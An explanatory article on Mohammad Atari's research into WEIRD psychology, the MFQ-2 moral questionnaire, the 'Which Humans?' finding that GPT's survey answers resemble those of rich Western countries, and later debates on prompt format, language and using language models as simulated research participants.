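# Mohammad Atari on "Which Humans?" and the WEIRD values of language models

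## Atari's research on culture and morality before language models

Mohammad Atari is a social psychologist who studies how moral values differ between societies. In recent years he has also studied whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reproduce or reduce those differences. He earned his doctorate at the University of Southern California, then worked with Joseph Henrich and Jonathan Schulz on the Historical Psychology Project as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard University. He now directs the Culture and Morality Lab at UMass Amherst, which combines experiments and fieldwork with computer analysis of texts. Outside psychology he is known mainly for a 2023 study of whose values OpenAI's GPT models reflect, which drew its ideas and tools from research on people.

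### The WEIRD problem

In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. They complained that psychologists study hardly anyone else. In the top journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, 68% of research subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

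This matters because people think and behave differently across the world, and Henrich and colleagues argued that on many measures Westerners sit at one end of the human range.

The Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment in economics, is one of their main cases. One player receives a sum of real money and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Players in industrialized countries, most of them students, typically offer 40 to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. Some researchers took this as evidence of an evolved, universal sense of fairness. Field teams then ran the game and its variants in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest societies, people made low offers and the other players accepted them. In almost half of the 23 societies, people also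 became more likely to refuse as offers grew very generous, which undergraduates do not do. In the Dictator Game, where the second player cannot refuse, American adults gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, objected that such results may reflect different interpretations of the situation rather than deep psychological differences. Someone who sees the offer as a gift that creates a debt is, in effect, playing a different game. This is a fair objection to what the games measure, but it weakens the argument about sampling less. If the game means different things to American students and the Tsimane, researchers still can't generalize from the students.

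Cultural differences also appear in tasks that don't involve money, such as spatial reasoning. Experimenters showed an arrow to speakers of Dutch and of Tzeltal, a Mayan language. The arrow pointed to their right, which was also north. The participants then turned 180 degrees to a second table and chose which of two arrows matched the one they had seen. Dutch speakers chose the arrow pointing right, while Tzeltal speakers chose the one pointing north, which was now to their left. Each choice fits the way the speaker's language describes space, though researchers still disagree about how to interpret these experiments.

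One of the paper's most famous examples, the Müller-Lyer illusion, has held up less well. In this illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Henrich and colleagues cited data in which American undergraduates were the most susceptible of 16 groups, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw no illusion. Amir and Firestone's *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025) challenges the cultural explanation of that pattern, so the case for human variety is better made without this example.

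### Putting a number on cultural distance

The word "WEIRD" invites people to sort countries into two boxes. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, a team that included Henrich, offered a continuous measure instead. They borrowed the fixation index, F_ST, from population genetics, where it measures how far two populations differ in the gene variants they carry. In their version a survey question takes the place of a gene, and the possible answers take the place of its variants. For a single question:

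F_ST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

Here H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from the two countries combined give different answers, and H_g is the chance that two people from the same country do.

If two countries are equal in size and half of each answers yes, two people disagree half the time whether or not they are from the same country, and the distance is 0. If everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no, people from the same country never disagree, and the distance is 1. If two thirds of one country and one third of the other say yes, H_T is 0.5 and H_g is about 0.44, which gives a distance of 0.11. The overall distance between two countries is the average across all questions.

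The method compares whole distributions of answers, while older measures compared national averages. Brazil and Turkey have almost the same average score on a well-known scale of individualism (38 and 37), but Brazilians' beliefs and values vary much more than Turks' do.

The answers came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and attitudes. Muthukrishna and colleagues used its waves from 2005 to 2014, which cover 170,247 people in 80 countries. They kept questions about values, beliefs and behaviour and dropped demographic ones. They also merged graded answers, counting "very important" and "rather important" as the same answer. People in some countries choose the ends of a scale more often than people in others, and merging keeps this habit from being counted as a difference in values. It also hides real differences of degree, so the distances are conservative.

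Canada lies 0.026 from the United States, Australia 0.035 and Great Britain 0.046. Japan is at 0.115, China at 0.150 and Egypt, the most distant country in the table, at 0.234. The scale is not linear, so Egypt is not strictly twice as far from the United States as Japan is. Regions within the United States differ by only 0.01 on average, while regions within India differ by 0.11, roughly the distance between the United States and Japan.

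The American scale also measures only a country's cultural distance from the United States. Norway, at 0.124, is farther away than Japan and a good deal farther than Zambia (0.083), though it is no less rich or Western than either. Sweden and Colombia are both a little over 0.1 from the United States, but 0.261 from each other. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest the scale only as a proxy for how WEIRD a country is. Atari later used it in both his research on morality and his test of GPT.

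### Moral Foundations Theory and its second questionnaire

Much of Atari's work belongs to Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first described in 2004. According to the theory, moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns that are available to people everywhere and that each culture develops in its own way. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity is the one that most often puzzles Western readers. Anthropologists found, for instance, that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. These acts harm and cheat no one, but they violate a rule about pollution.

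For years researchers measured these concerns with a 30-item questionnaire from 2011, which its creators validated largely on English-speaking visitors to a Western academic website. It worked poorly in many non-Western samples, where items meant to measure the same foundation did not correlate well with one another. In a 2020 study of Iran with Jesse Graham and Morteza Dehghani, Atari found that some items were hard to translate into Farsi and that the scores of Iranians and Americans were not directly comparable.

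In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues therefore developed a second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) from scratch. They wrote 116 candidate statements and tested them in India and the United States, then added Iran, then moved to Ecuador and China, dropping statements that failed in any of these places. They gave the remaining 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other populations, from Argentina to the United Arab Emirates, with about 205 people in each. The final questionnaire has 36 items. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

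In their main change to the theory, Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality, the concern that people receive equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, the concern that people receive what their effort or merit deserves. Critics had said that fairness conflated the two. An equality item reads "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." A proportionality item reads "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." A typical purity item is "I believe chastity is an important virtue."

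People's scores on the two kinds of fairness, equality and proportionality, had an average correlation of 0.21 across the 19 populations, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. But equality is associated with the political left and proportionality with the right, so a single fairness score hides this difference. The new questionnaire also predicted related attitudes and traits better than the old one, explaining an average of 37% of the variation, compared with 30%.

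Scores on all six foundations tended to rise with cultural distance from the United States. The link was strongest for purity (a correlation of 0.43), followed by loyalty (0.25). The other four lay between 0.15 and 0.18, and the one for equality did not survive correction for multiple tests. Average scores from six of the countries give a sense of the spread:

| Country | Cultural distance from the US | Care | Loyalty | Purity |
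|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.053 | 3.84 | 3.22 | 2.58 |
| Argentina | 0.071 | 3.84 | 3.58 | 2.60 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.63 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.80 |
| Morocco | 0.149 | 4.21 | 4.16 | 3.93 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.19 |

Atari and colleagues also examined how the foundations relate to one another. Earlier researchers had grouped care and fairness as "individualizing" concerns, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" concerns, which hold groups together. In American data from the old questionnaire, covering 262,629 people, these two clusters were barely connected. In 16 of the 19 new populations, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand showed a division similar to the American one, with care and equality separate from the rest. In Peru, equality grouped with purity, but with only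 205 respondents, that result may not hold up in a larger sample.

The foundation most strongly tied to the others was authority in 14 of the 19 populations, equality in Belgium, and loyalty in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Argentina. Care was more central the farther a society was from the United States. In most of these populations, concerns about suffering and obedience are linked, so the difference is not that Westerners care about suffering while others care about obedience. The habit of treating these concerns as opposed seems to be particular to some societies.

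### Whether the scores are comparable

Comparing countries' scores assumes that a 4 in Cairo means the same as a 4 in Dublin. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and the most serious criticism of the old questionnaire was that it lacked it. Iurino and Saucier tested a 20-item version in 27 countries in 2020 and concluded that it was not invariant enough to compare scores meaningfully. If equally devout people in two countries respond differently to the wording of an item, part of the difference between their countries' scores comes from the wording.

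Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz reported contrary evidence in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019). They tested a short form of the same questionnaire in 30 societies and found that its structure held in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. Atari and colleagues still had doubts because that analysis sorted societies into two groups, and two large groups can match even when the countries within them differ.

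Atari and colleagues responded by testing the MFQ-2 country by country. They estimated what share of the items' baseline levels differed between populations, with 25% as the usual limit of tolerance. The share was 5% for care, 11% for proportionality, 17% for authority, 22% for equality and 24.6% for loyalty. Purity exceeded the limit at 39.5%, and they advise caution in comparing national averages on it.

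This matters because purity is also the foundation on which countries differ most. Atari and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, but by their own percentages those two countries account for less than a quarter of it. Even so, Egypt's average on purity is about 1.7 points above Ireland's on a five-point scale, and wording alone seems unlikely to produce a gap that large. People in Egypt probably do value purity more than people in Ireland, though the exact size of the difference is unreliable.

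Japan has the lowest average of all 19 populations on five of the six foundations, which raises a separate doubt. Japanese respondents may hold weaker moral convictions across the board, or they may just avoid the top of the scale, and tests of invariance can miss a uniform habit like that. As Atari and colleagues acknowledge, the samples are also limited to people educated enough to complete an online survey. They include no one from the small-scale societies that supplied the sharpest contrasts in the 2010 paper.

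### What he expected of systems trained on Western text

By 2023 AI researchers routinely described language models as "human-level" or "human-like", but years of research had given Atari reasons to distrust the word "human" in such phrases. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) argued that a model would probably pick up WEIRD habits. Models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the Internet, and people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate or online. The paper cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no Internet access. English also dominates language technology. Developers then adjust their models to avoid harmful or offensive answers, and societies disagree about what is offensive. "We realised that the psychology of GPT might also be WEIRD," Atari said later in IT Brief Australia's *AI may sound human...but whose values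 does it reflect?* (2026).

The questionnaire results suggest where such a bias would appear in moral matters. If a model were trained mainly on American writing, its training data would present care and loyalty as opposing values far more often than as parts of one outlook, and would contain comparatively little writing by people who value chastity as highly as Egyptians do.

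## "Which Humans?" and the evidence that models have WEIRD values

In a paper posted in September 2023, Atari and colleagues tested this expectation by treating GPT as one more country in the World Values Survey (WVS). They gave it the survey's questions and looked at which countries' answers were closest to its own.

### GPT as a country in the survey

The human answers came from the survey's seventh wave, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022. After cleaning, the data covered 94,278 adults in 65 nations. Each country's sample represents its adult population, and interviewers questioned most people face to face at home. The questions cover religion, family, trust, corruption, politics and many other topics.

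Atari and colleagues sent the questions to GPT through OpenAI's programming interface and collected 1,000 answers to each, about as many as the survey gets from a country. These answers are repeated draws from one model, not responses from 1,000 people. After more cleaning, they had 262 variables to compare. In their main text, they call the model only "GPT". *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of such tests, lists it as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

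"Which Humans?" put all the variables on a common scale, measured the distance between every pair of countries, counting GPT as one, and grouped the closest ones. GPT's nearest neighbours were the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group was Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. The pattern was similar when questions on happiness, trust, economics and politics were analysed separately, and GPT was especially close to WEIRD countries in its political attitudes.

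The paper's best-known number comes from a different calculation. For each country, the team correlated the average human answers with GPT's average answers across all the questions. A high correlation means that GPT tends to score high on the same questions as the country's people do. The team then compared these similarity scores with each country's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries with both figures, the correlation was −0.70, so the farther a country was culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers tended to resemble GPT's.

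The rank correlation was −0.72, and the relationship held in a model that accounted for similarities between countries in the same region. Similarity to GPT also rose with a country's score on the UN's Human Development Index (a correlation of 0.85), the logarithm of its GDP per person (0.85) and the share of its population online (0.69).

### Shampoo, hair and beard

Societies differ in more than values, so the team added two short psychological tasks. In one, the triad task, people see three items and say which two are most closely related. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", someone might pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because people use shampoo on hair. Psychologists call the first kind of pairing analytic and the second holistic. Analytic pairings are more common in WEIRD societies.

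Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 such triads 1,100 times and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The human samples are weaker here than in the survey, because in all but one population the participants took the task on a research website, which limited them to people who had Internet access and chose to visit. The exception was the Mapuche, an indigenous people of South America, whom researchers interviewed individually.

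The other task usually asks people to complete sentences that begin "I am...". WEIRD participants mostly list personal traits, such as being hard-working, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. GPT was instead asked to list ten ways "an average person" might identify themselves, and it mostly listed personal traits.

This shows what kind of person the model presents as typical, not how it describes itself. It also makes the comparison uneven, because the human participants described themselves. And a request in English for an average person could reasonably lead to a description of an average English speaker.

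### Near the West, but not inside it

On a two-dimensional map of the countries, the model appears among the Western ones, and IT Brief wrote that it "landed squarely within the Western group". But in a related analysis, the two main dimensions captured only 34.3% of the variation in answers, and GPT was an outlier among all the human populations on the third and fourth dimensions.

Atari and colleagues report two compatible findings. GPT's answers as a whole are unlike those of any nation, but the nations they come closest to are mostly WEIRD. The popular summary that GPT "thinks like a Westerner" leaves out the first finding.

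The paper's abstract mistakenly cites the −0.70 as evidence that GPT's performance on "cognitive psychological tasks" resembles that of WEIRD people and that the resemblance declines with distance from them. That figure comes from the survey of values and attitudes. The main text gives no comparable statistic for the triad and "I am" tasks, so there is much less evidence about thinking styles than the abstract implies.

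The −0.70 correlation adds little to the earlier finding that GPT's answers lie near American ones. The cultural distances come from earlier waves of the WVS, which repeats many of its questions from wave to wave. If GPT had simply copied the average American answers, its similarity to each country would be America's similarity to that country, which is bound to fall as distance from America rises. The correlation does carry some information, since it could have gone the other way if GPT had answered like Egyptians.

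The checks against development, income and Internet use largely deal with this, because those figures come from outside the survey. Similarity to GPT does rise with a country's wealth and development, though the checks show only that GPT resembles rich countries in its survey answers. "Western" may not be the right word for the pattern, since the correlations with development and income are stronger than the one with distance from the United States.

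In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the five WEIRD traits. They put 47 WVS questions to GPT-3.5 Instruct and compared its answers with those of people in 64 countries and territories. The model better represented countries that scored higher on any of the five traits. When the team considered all five together, only "Western" and "Rich" still mattered, and "Rich" had the larger coefficient (−0.47 against −0.32, where a negative number means a smaller gap between model and people). With 64 countries, that difference is too small to settle which trait matters more. The overall result still fits Atari's own correlations and suggests that the model represents the world's poorer populations worst.

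Qi and colleagues also found that East Asia and Russia were fairly well represented when they prompted the model to answer as an average person from each country. This shows that GPT-3.5 could imitate Japanese or Russian respondents better than it could imitate many others. It doesn't directly challenge Atari, because the prompts didn't test whether the model's ordinary answers resembled those of Japanese or Russian respondents.

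Atari and colleagues think the training data are the most likely cause of the bias, which they sum up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", but they didn't test this. Qi and colleagues tested it indirectly by using Internet statistics to estimate how much each country contributes to the training data. The share of a country's people who are online didn't reliably explain any of the bias. A rating of Internet freedom explained some of it, but most of the link with wealth remained. The human raters whose preferences developers use to adjust their models are another possible source of the bias, and companies publish little about them.

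### Do the answers depend on the format?

This evidence depends on a model having something like a stable set of answers to measure, which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each from a different developer, and challenged three assumptions behind such studies.

They first tested whether the models' answers were stable. They took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered and changed only the presentation, for instance by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

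The models were also unstable when they judged job applications. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models which they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results greatly for some values and hardly at all for others. Some of the changes to the prompts are less trivial than Khan and colleagues suggest, because a hiring manager and a career coach, two of the roles they assigned, might sensibly read a letter differently.

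A question's format can mislead researchers about a model's values. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time.

The criticism applies in principle to "Which Humans?", because its main text reports no test with reversed or reworded options. If format effects are haphazard, they should largely cancel out over 262 variables, and would weaken the link with cultural distance more than create it. If they push every answer the same way along the scale, the similarity scores hardly change, because adding a constant to a list of numbers doesn't change its correlation with another list. The format would have to push GPT toward rich countries' answers on question after question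 to produce the −0.70 correlation by accident, which is possible but seems unlikely.

The claim that GPT is an outlier is more vulnerable because it rests on distances between answers, which change if all of GPT's answers shift by the same amount. Part of GPT's apparent difference from people could therefore come from how it handles a numbered list. The same shift could also change which countries appear closest to GPT, so its closeness to Uruguay is weak evidence of shared values.

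Khan and colleagues also tested extrapolation, meaning whether a model's resemblance to a culture on a few issues predicts its resemblance on others. They grouped countries using some of six cultural dimensions and compared the result with the grouping from all six. Agreement was close to chance with one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some rise was inevitable, because the partial set approaches the full set as dimensions are added. Data from people showed the same pattern. This is a good reason to distrust a study that asks a model ten questions about individualism, but a weak reason to distrust a survey as broad as the WVS. The concern does apply to Atari's cognitive tasks, where a single exercise represents a whole style of thinking.

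The third assumption was that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a chosen country. With a standard instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of different countries were from one another. An optimized prompt with examples cut this to 1.94, so people from some other country were still a better guide than the model. Other researchers have had more success. *Measuring the Machine* summarizes a study in which naming the culture improved the match for over 70% of countries, though it didn't remove the bias. This part of the criticism doesn't affect the main survey result, because Atari's team was studying the model's default answers. If anything, it supports their view that models are outliers.

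Khan and colleagues say their work does not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". The best reply is to check whether the same pattern appears when other researchers use different questions, formats and models.

### Asking in other languages

Atari told IT Brief that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results stayed largely the same. The article gives no figures. Using Spanish helps test whether the Western slant could come from asking questions in English, but it is a weak test because much Spanish text comes from Spain and from countries such as Argentina, which is culturally closer to the United States than Japan is. Arabic or Amharic would provide a stronger test.

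In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 13 survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion or abortion are ever justifiable, using the languages that interviewers had used in each country. If a model picked up a people's morals along with their language, its answers in Arabic should have resembled those of Arabic speakers. The answers did vary by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries and less well elsewhere.

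The model's answers also showed smaller differences between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries than the surveys did, mainly because of questions on sex, abortion, divorce and euthanasia. The paper is inconsistent about these questions. It describes the model as stricter than people outside the West, but also says that the model's answers cluster in the range of Western countries, where people accept these things more. The second description fits the overall result better.

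Other topics followed different patterns. The model's answers condemned bribery and fare-dodging almost everywhere, and more harshly than people's did. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did. A single "WEIRD bias" doesn't describe all of this. The study had only 13 questions, so it can't replace a broad survey, but it shows that translation alone doesn't remove the pattern.

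Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) found in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* that language matters more than this suggests. They gave psychological tests to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. The Chinese answers put more weight on relationships and context, as Dolan (2026) describes in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. In Chinese, when the models chose between pairs of circles representing a person and their relatives or colleagues, they picked circles that overlapped more. They were also more likely to explain behaviour by circumstances rather than personality. When the team asked for help with advertising, the models favoured slogans about protecting the family in Chinese and slogans about personal benefit in English.

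If this is right, the analytic style that Atari found in the triad task may partly result from prompting in English. That wouldn't overturn his conclusion, since a model's answers can shift toward a Chinese style of thinking and still be closer to the Dutch one.

Sun and Wang (2025) dispute this finding in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*. They ran similar tests with more questions on eight newer models and found almost no consistent effect of language. They couldn't repeat the original exactly because Lu's team hadn't released its test items, and they also made other changes, such as requiring a reason for every answer. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. That experiment was poorly suited to detecting a difference, because Lu's team had found that a cue of this kind could make English answers resemble Chinese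 ones.

The size of the effect of prompt language may depend on the question. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, GPT-4o rated the same description of a person's depression almost the same in English (68.2) and Chinese (66.7), but its rating of how likely it was to recommend a therapist fell from 81.2 in English to 72.3 in Chinese. Choosing a language can therefore change a model's advice, but it is not a dependable way to get the model to express the values of the people who speak that language.

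### Models in 2026

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Atari and colleagues predicted in 2023 that larger models would not necessarily be less WEIRD, and tests from 2026 mostly support this prediction. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), a model asked to answer as a "typical person" landed among the Catholic countries of Europe on a standard map of world values. Its answers also varied far less than those of real people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test of five GPT models that placed them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The general region has been much steadier than the exact location, which changes with the method, as Khan's results would suggest.

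Perhaps the most useful of these tests uses personal dilemmas instead of a questionnaire. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) presented GPT-5.4, a Claude model and a Gemini model with ten dilemmas, set in ten countries and written in seven languages. It compared the 840 pieces of advice with WVS data on each country. All three models leaned toward individualism, by an average of 0.76 on the study's scale. The gap was widest for Nigeria (1.85), followed by India (0.82).

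For Japan, the models' advice was instead more collectivist than the survey warranted (−0.43), apparently because they reproduced an old stereotype of the country. The lean toward individualism was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in dilemmas about authority at work. Changing the language had no consistent effect. Using native languages made Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4.

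The set of dilemmas is small, and Khan's warning about extrapolation applies. But free-form advice can't depend on the order of numbered options, so these results and the survey results together make it hard to believe that the pattern is only an artefact of format. The Japanese result also suggests that a model can misjudge a country by exaggerating how different it is, an error that distance from the West doesn't capture.

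### The UN's chart

The idea that ChatGPT is closer to some countries than to others has also reached development policy. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) discusses AI in its 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, whose foreword compares AI to a mirror of the societies that shape it. *The UNDP thinks the world is falling behind* (2025), an article on the Zimbabwean technology site Techzim, describes a chart in the report that relates countries to ChatGPT and places Zimbabwe far from the United States. Techzim doesn't say where the data came from, but the description resembles the main graph in "Which Humans?".

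Techzim concluded that the way ChatGPT communicates may often feel "culturally off" to Zimbabweans. That may well be true, but Atari's data can't show it, because the study compared answers to survey questions and nobody rated a conversation. "Which Humans?" hasn't appeared in a journal, and Henrich's publications page lists it as a 2023 preprint.

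## Can language models replace participants or code texts in psychology?

Some psychologists now use language models to stand in for human participants or to classify texts. If the models lean toward the values of rich Western countries, both uses could bias research findings in the same direction. Atari has argued against careless versions of both, though the best evidence for these uses is stronger than his warnings suggest.

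### The case for using models

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from five published papers. Some described petty offences, such as shouting at a waiter or taking another driver's parking spot, while others described good deeds, such as rescuing a person from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95. In the one dataset that allowed a breakdown by gender and age, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for every group. The team also checked that the model hadn't simply memorized the scenarios.

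Silicon sampling means using a model's answers in place of people's. It is fast and avoids the fatigue that long surveys cause in people. Dillion and colleagues suggested using it to try out early ideas, test draft survey questions and double-check results from people.

They were more cautious than their title suggests. They expected models to work best for Western English speakers and not at all for groups such as the Hadza, and they warned that any one model can act as "only a single participant". GPT-3.5's judgments also differed from people's where values conflict. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not.

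The 0.95 is also a correlation between averages. The scenarios range from cruelty to lifesaving, so a model can score very high by ranking the acts roughly as most people would, even if it has no information about how much people disagree.

In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) make the case for using models to code texts, meaning to label them for emotions, values and the like. Psychologists have mostly relied on dictionaries, which count words from a list, or on classifiers, which need many hand-labelled examples. Rathje and colleagues instead asked GPT about each of nearly 48,000 tweets, headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages, for instance whether a tweet was positive, neutral or negative. On headlines, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of sentiment and emotion had an average correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, compared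 with 0.28 for dictionaries.

Specialized classifiers still tended to do better than GPT. Across 14 comparisons, the best GPT model had an average F1 score of 0.67 and the best specialized model 0.74. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) But GPT needed no training data, and its F1 score in eight African languages rose quickly, from 0.46 with GPT-3.5 to 0.60 with GPT-4 Turbo. Rathje and colleagues argued that such a tool could help psychology move beyond WEIRD samples, because many languages have no dictionary or classifier for analyzing text. This argument is a serious challenge to Atari because it shares his concern about psychology's reliance on those samples.

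### A thousand answers from one respondent

In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) coined the word "GPTology" for using language models in psychology without enough attention to their limits. They compared it to the early days of brain scanning, when careless statistics could produce signs of brain activity in a dead salmon.

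To test silicon sampling, they had GPT-3.5 complete the MFQ-2, Atari's questionnaire on moral values, 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from the 19 populations in his earlier study. The variance of GPT's scores was 43 to 121 times smaller than the human variance, depending on the moral foundation, even at the settings that produce the most varied answers. Pooling 19 populations widens the human spread, but this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT also varied less on a personality test than liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately.

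The reason lies in how a model produces an answer. It gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Here z_i is the score of word i, the sum runs over all possible words, and T is the "temperature", a setting the researcher can change. Suppose the options "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" have scores of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A researcher who asks 1,000 times will get about 840 answers of "agree", which looks like a survey in which 84% of people agree. At a temperature of 2, the same scores give probabilities of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the apparent level of agreement falls by a quarter only because the researcher changed the temperature.

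Abdurahman and colleagues liken running one model repeatedly to asking one participant the same question over and over. They argue that the spread of the answers reflects the model's confidence, not how much people differ. That is a little too strong, since a model trained on many people's writing could in principle give each answer a probability that matches its popularity. But even a perfect match on every question wouldn't make the runs equivalent to a sample of people. People differ from one another in lasting ways, so someone who cares a lot about loyalty tends to care about authority too, whereas repeated runs of one model differ only by chance.

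This probably also explains why the correlations among the six moral values in GPT's answers looked very different from the human ones, which they present as a separate failure. The human correlations come from lasting differences between people, and the 1,000 runs had no such differences between them. Models do seem to contain information about which attitudes go together, but repeated questioning is a poor way to extract it. Hommel and Arslan, in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, extracted it from the wording of the questions alone, and *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports a similar result for values.

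Abdurahman and colleagues list "Which Humans?" among the studies that used repeated prompting. The criticism barely affects that paper's main correlation, which uses only GPT's average answers.

They are less fair to Dillion and colleagues. They quote Dillion's team as writing that silicon sampling lets researchers simulate a diverse population, and call the idea premature. The original sentence goes on to warn that models can still match some groups worse than others. The two teams agree on most of the models' limits and differ mainly in how useful they expect models to be despite them.

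### Simulated participants since then

The best evidence for simulation comes from experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 105,165 participants. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond. Its predictions of 476 treatment effects correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so a model can predict it without reproducing the variety of individual opinions. This success covers only the United States, where Atari would expect models to do best.

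Simulations are much worse at reproducing null results than at reproducing effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published studies. Depending on the model, simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. If one model had both rates, a researcher would learn almost nothing from a significant result.

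Missing variance is probably part of the cause. Significance tests compare a difference with the spread of the answers. If the variance is 43 times too small, the standard error is about 6.6 times too small (the square root of 43), so a difference far too small to be significant in a human sample can easily pass the test.

Newer chatbots may even be worse stand-ins for participants than older ones. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled data from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychological experiments and measured how well models predicted each response. "Base" models, which have only learned to predict text, did better than the assistants that developers make from them. The difference was small, but it grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Abdurahman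 and colleagues tested an assistant, so some of what they found may come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and not from language models as such.

Further training can also help. After training on people's choices in earlier experiments, a model called Centaur predicted behaviour in new tasks better than before. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies the same approach to 14 base models, some tiny by current standards.

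Another remedy is to give the model a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues found that adding details such as age, gender, nationality and education made almost no difference to how well models predicted individuals. Richer information works better. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues that built simulations of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations matched these people's answers to a large American survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

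*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* aims to reduce both models' bias toward Western values and the lack of variety in their answers. Its method turns some of the answers real people gave in the World Values Survey into short descriptions of their values, then has a model answer other questions as each person. The team tested this for ten countries, with models including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. It usually worked better than prompts that gave only a country or demographic details, and it helped most for countries that models represent poorly, such as Ghana.

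The answers were still too uniform. Raising the temperature spreads them out but also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. If the three options in the earlier example are numbered 1 to 3, going from a temperature of 1 to 2 moves the average answer from 1.20 to 1.51. The team therefore added a correction:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is the option's number, and q_k is the new probability. The first factor is the usual effect of temperature, and the team set β so that the average answer stayed the same. For each question, they chose the temperature that best fitted people's answers to the other questions. The corrected answers varied about as much as people's.

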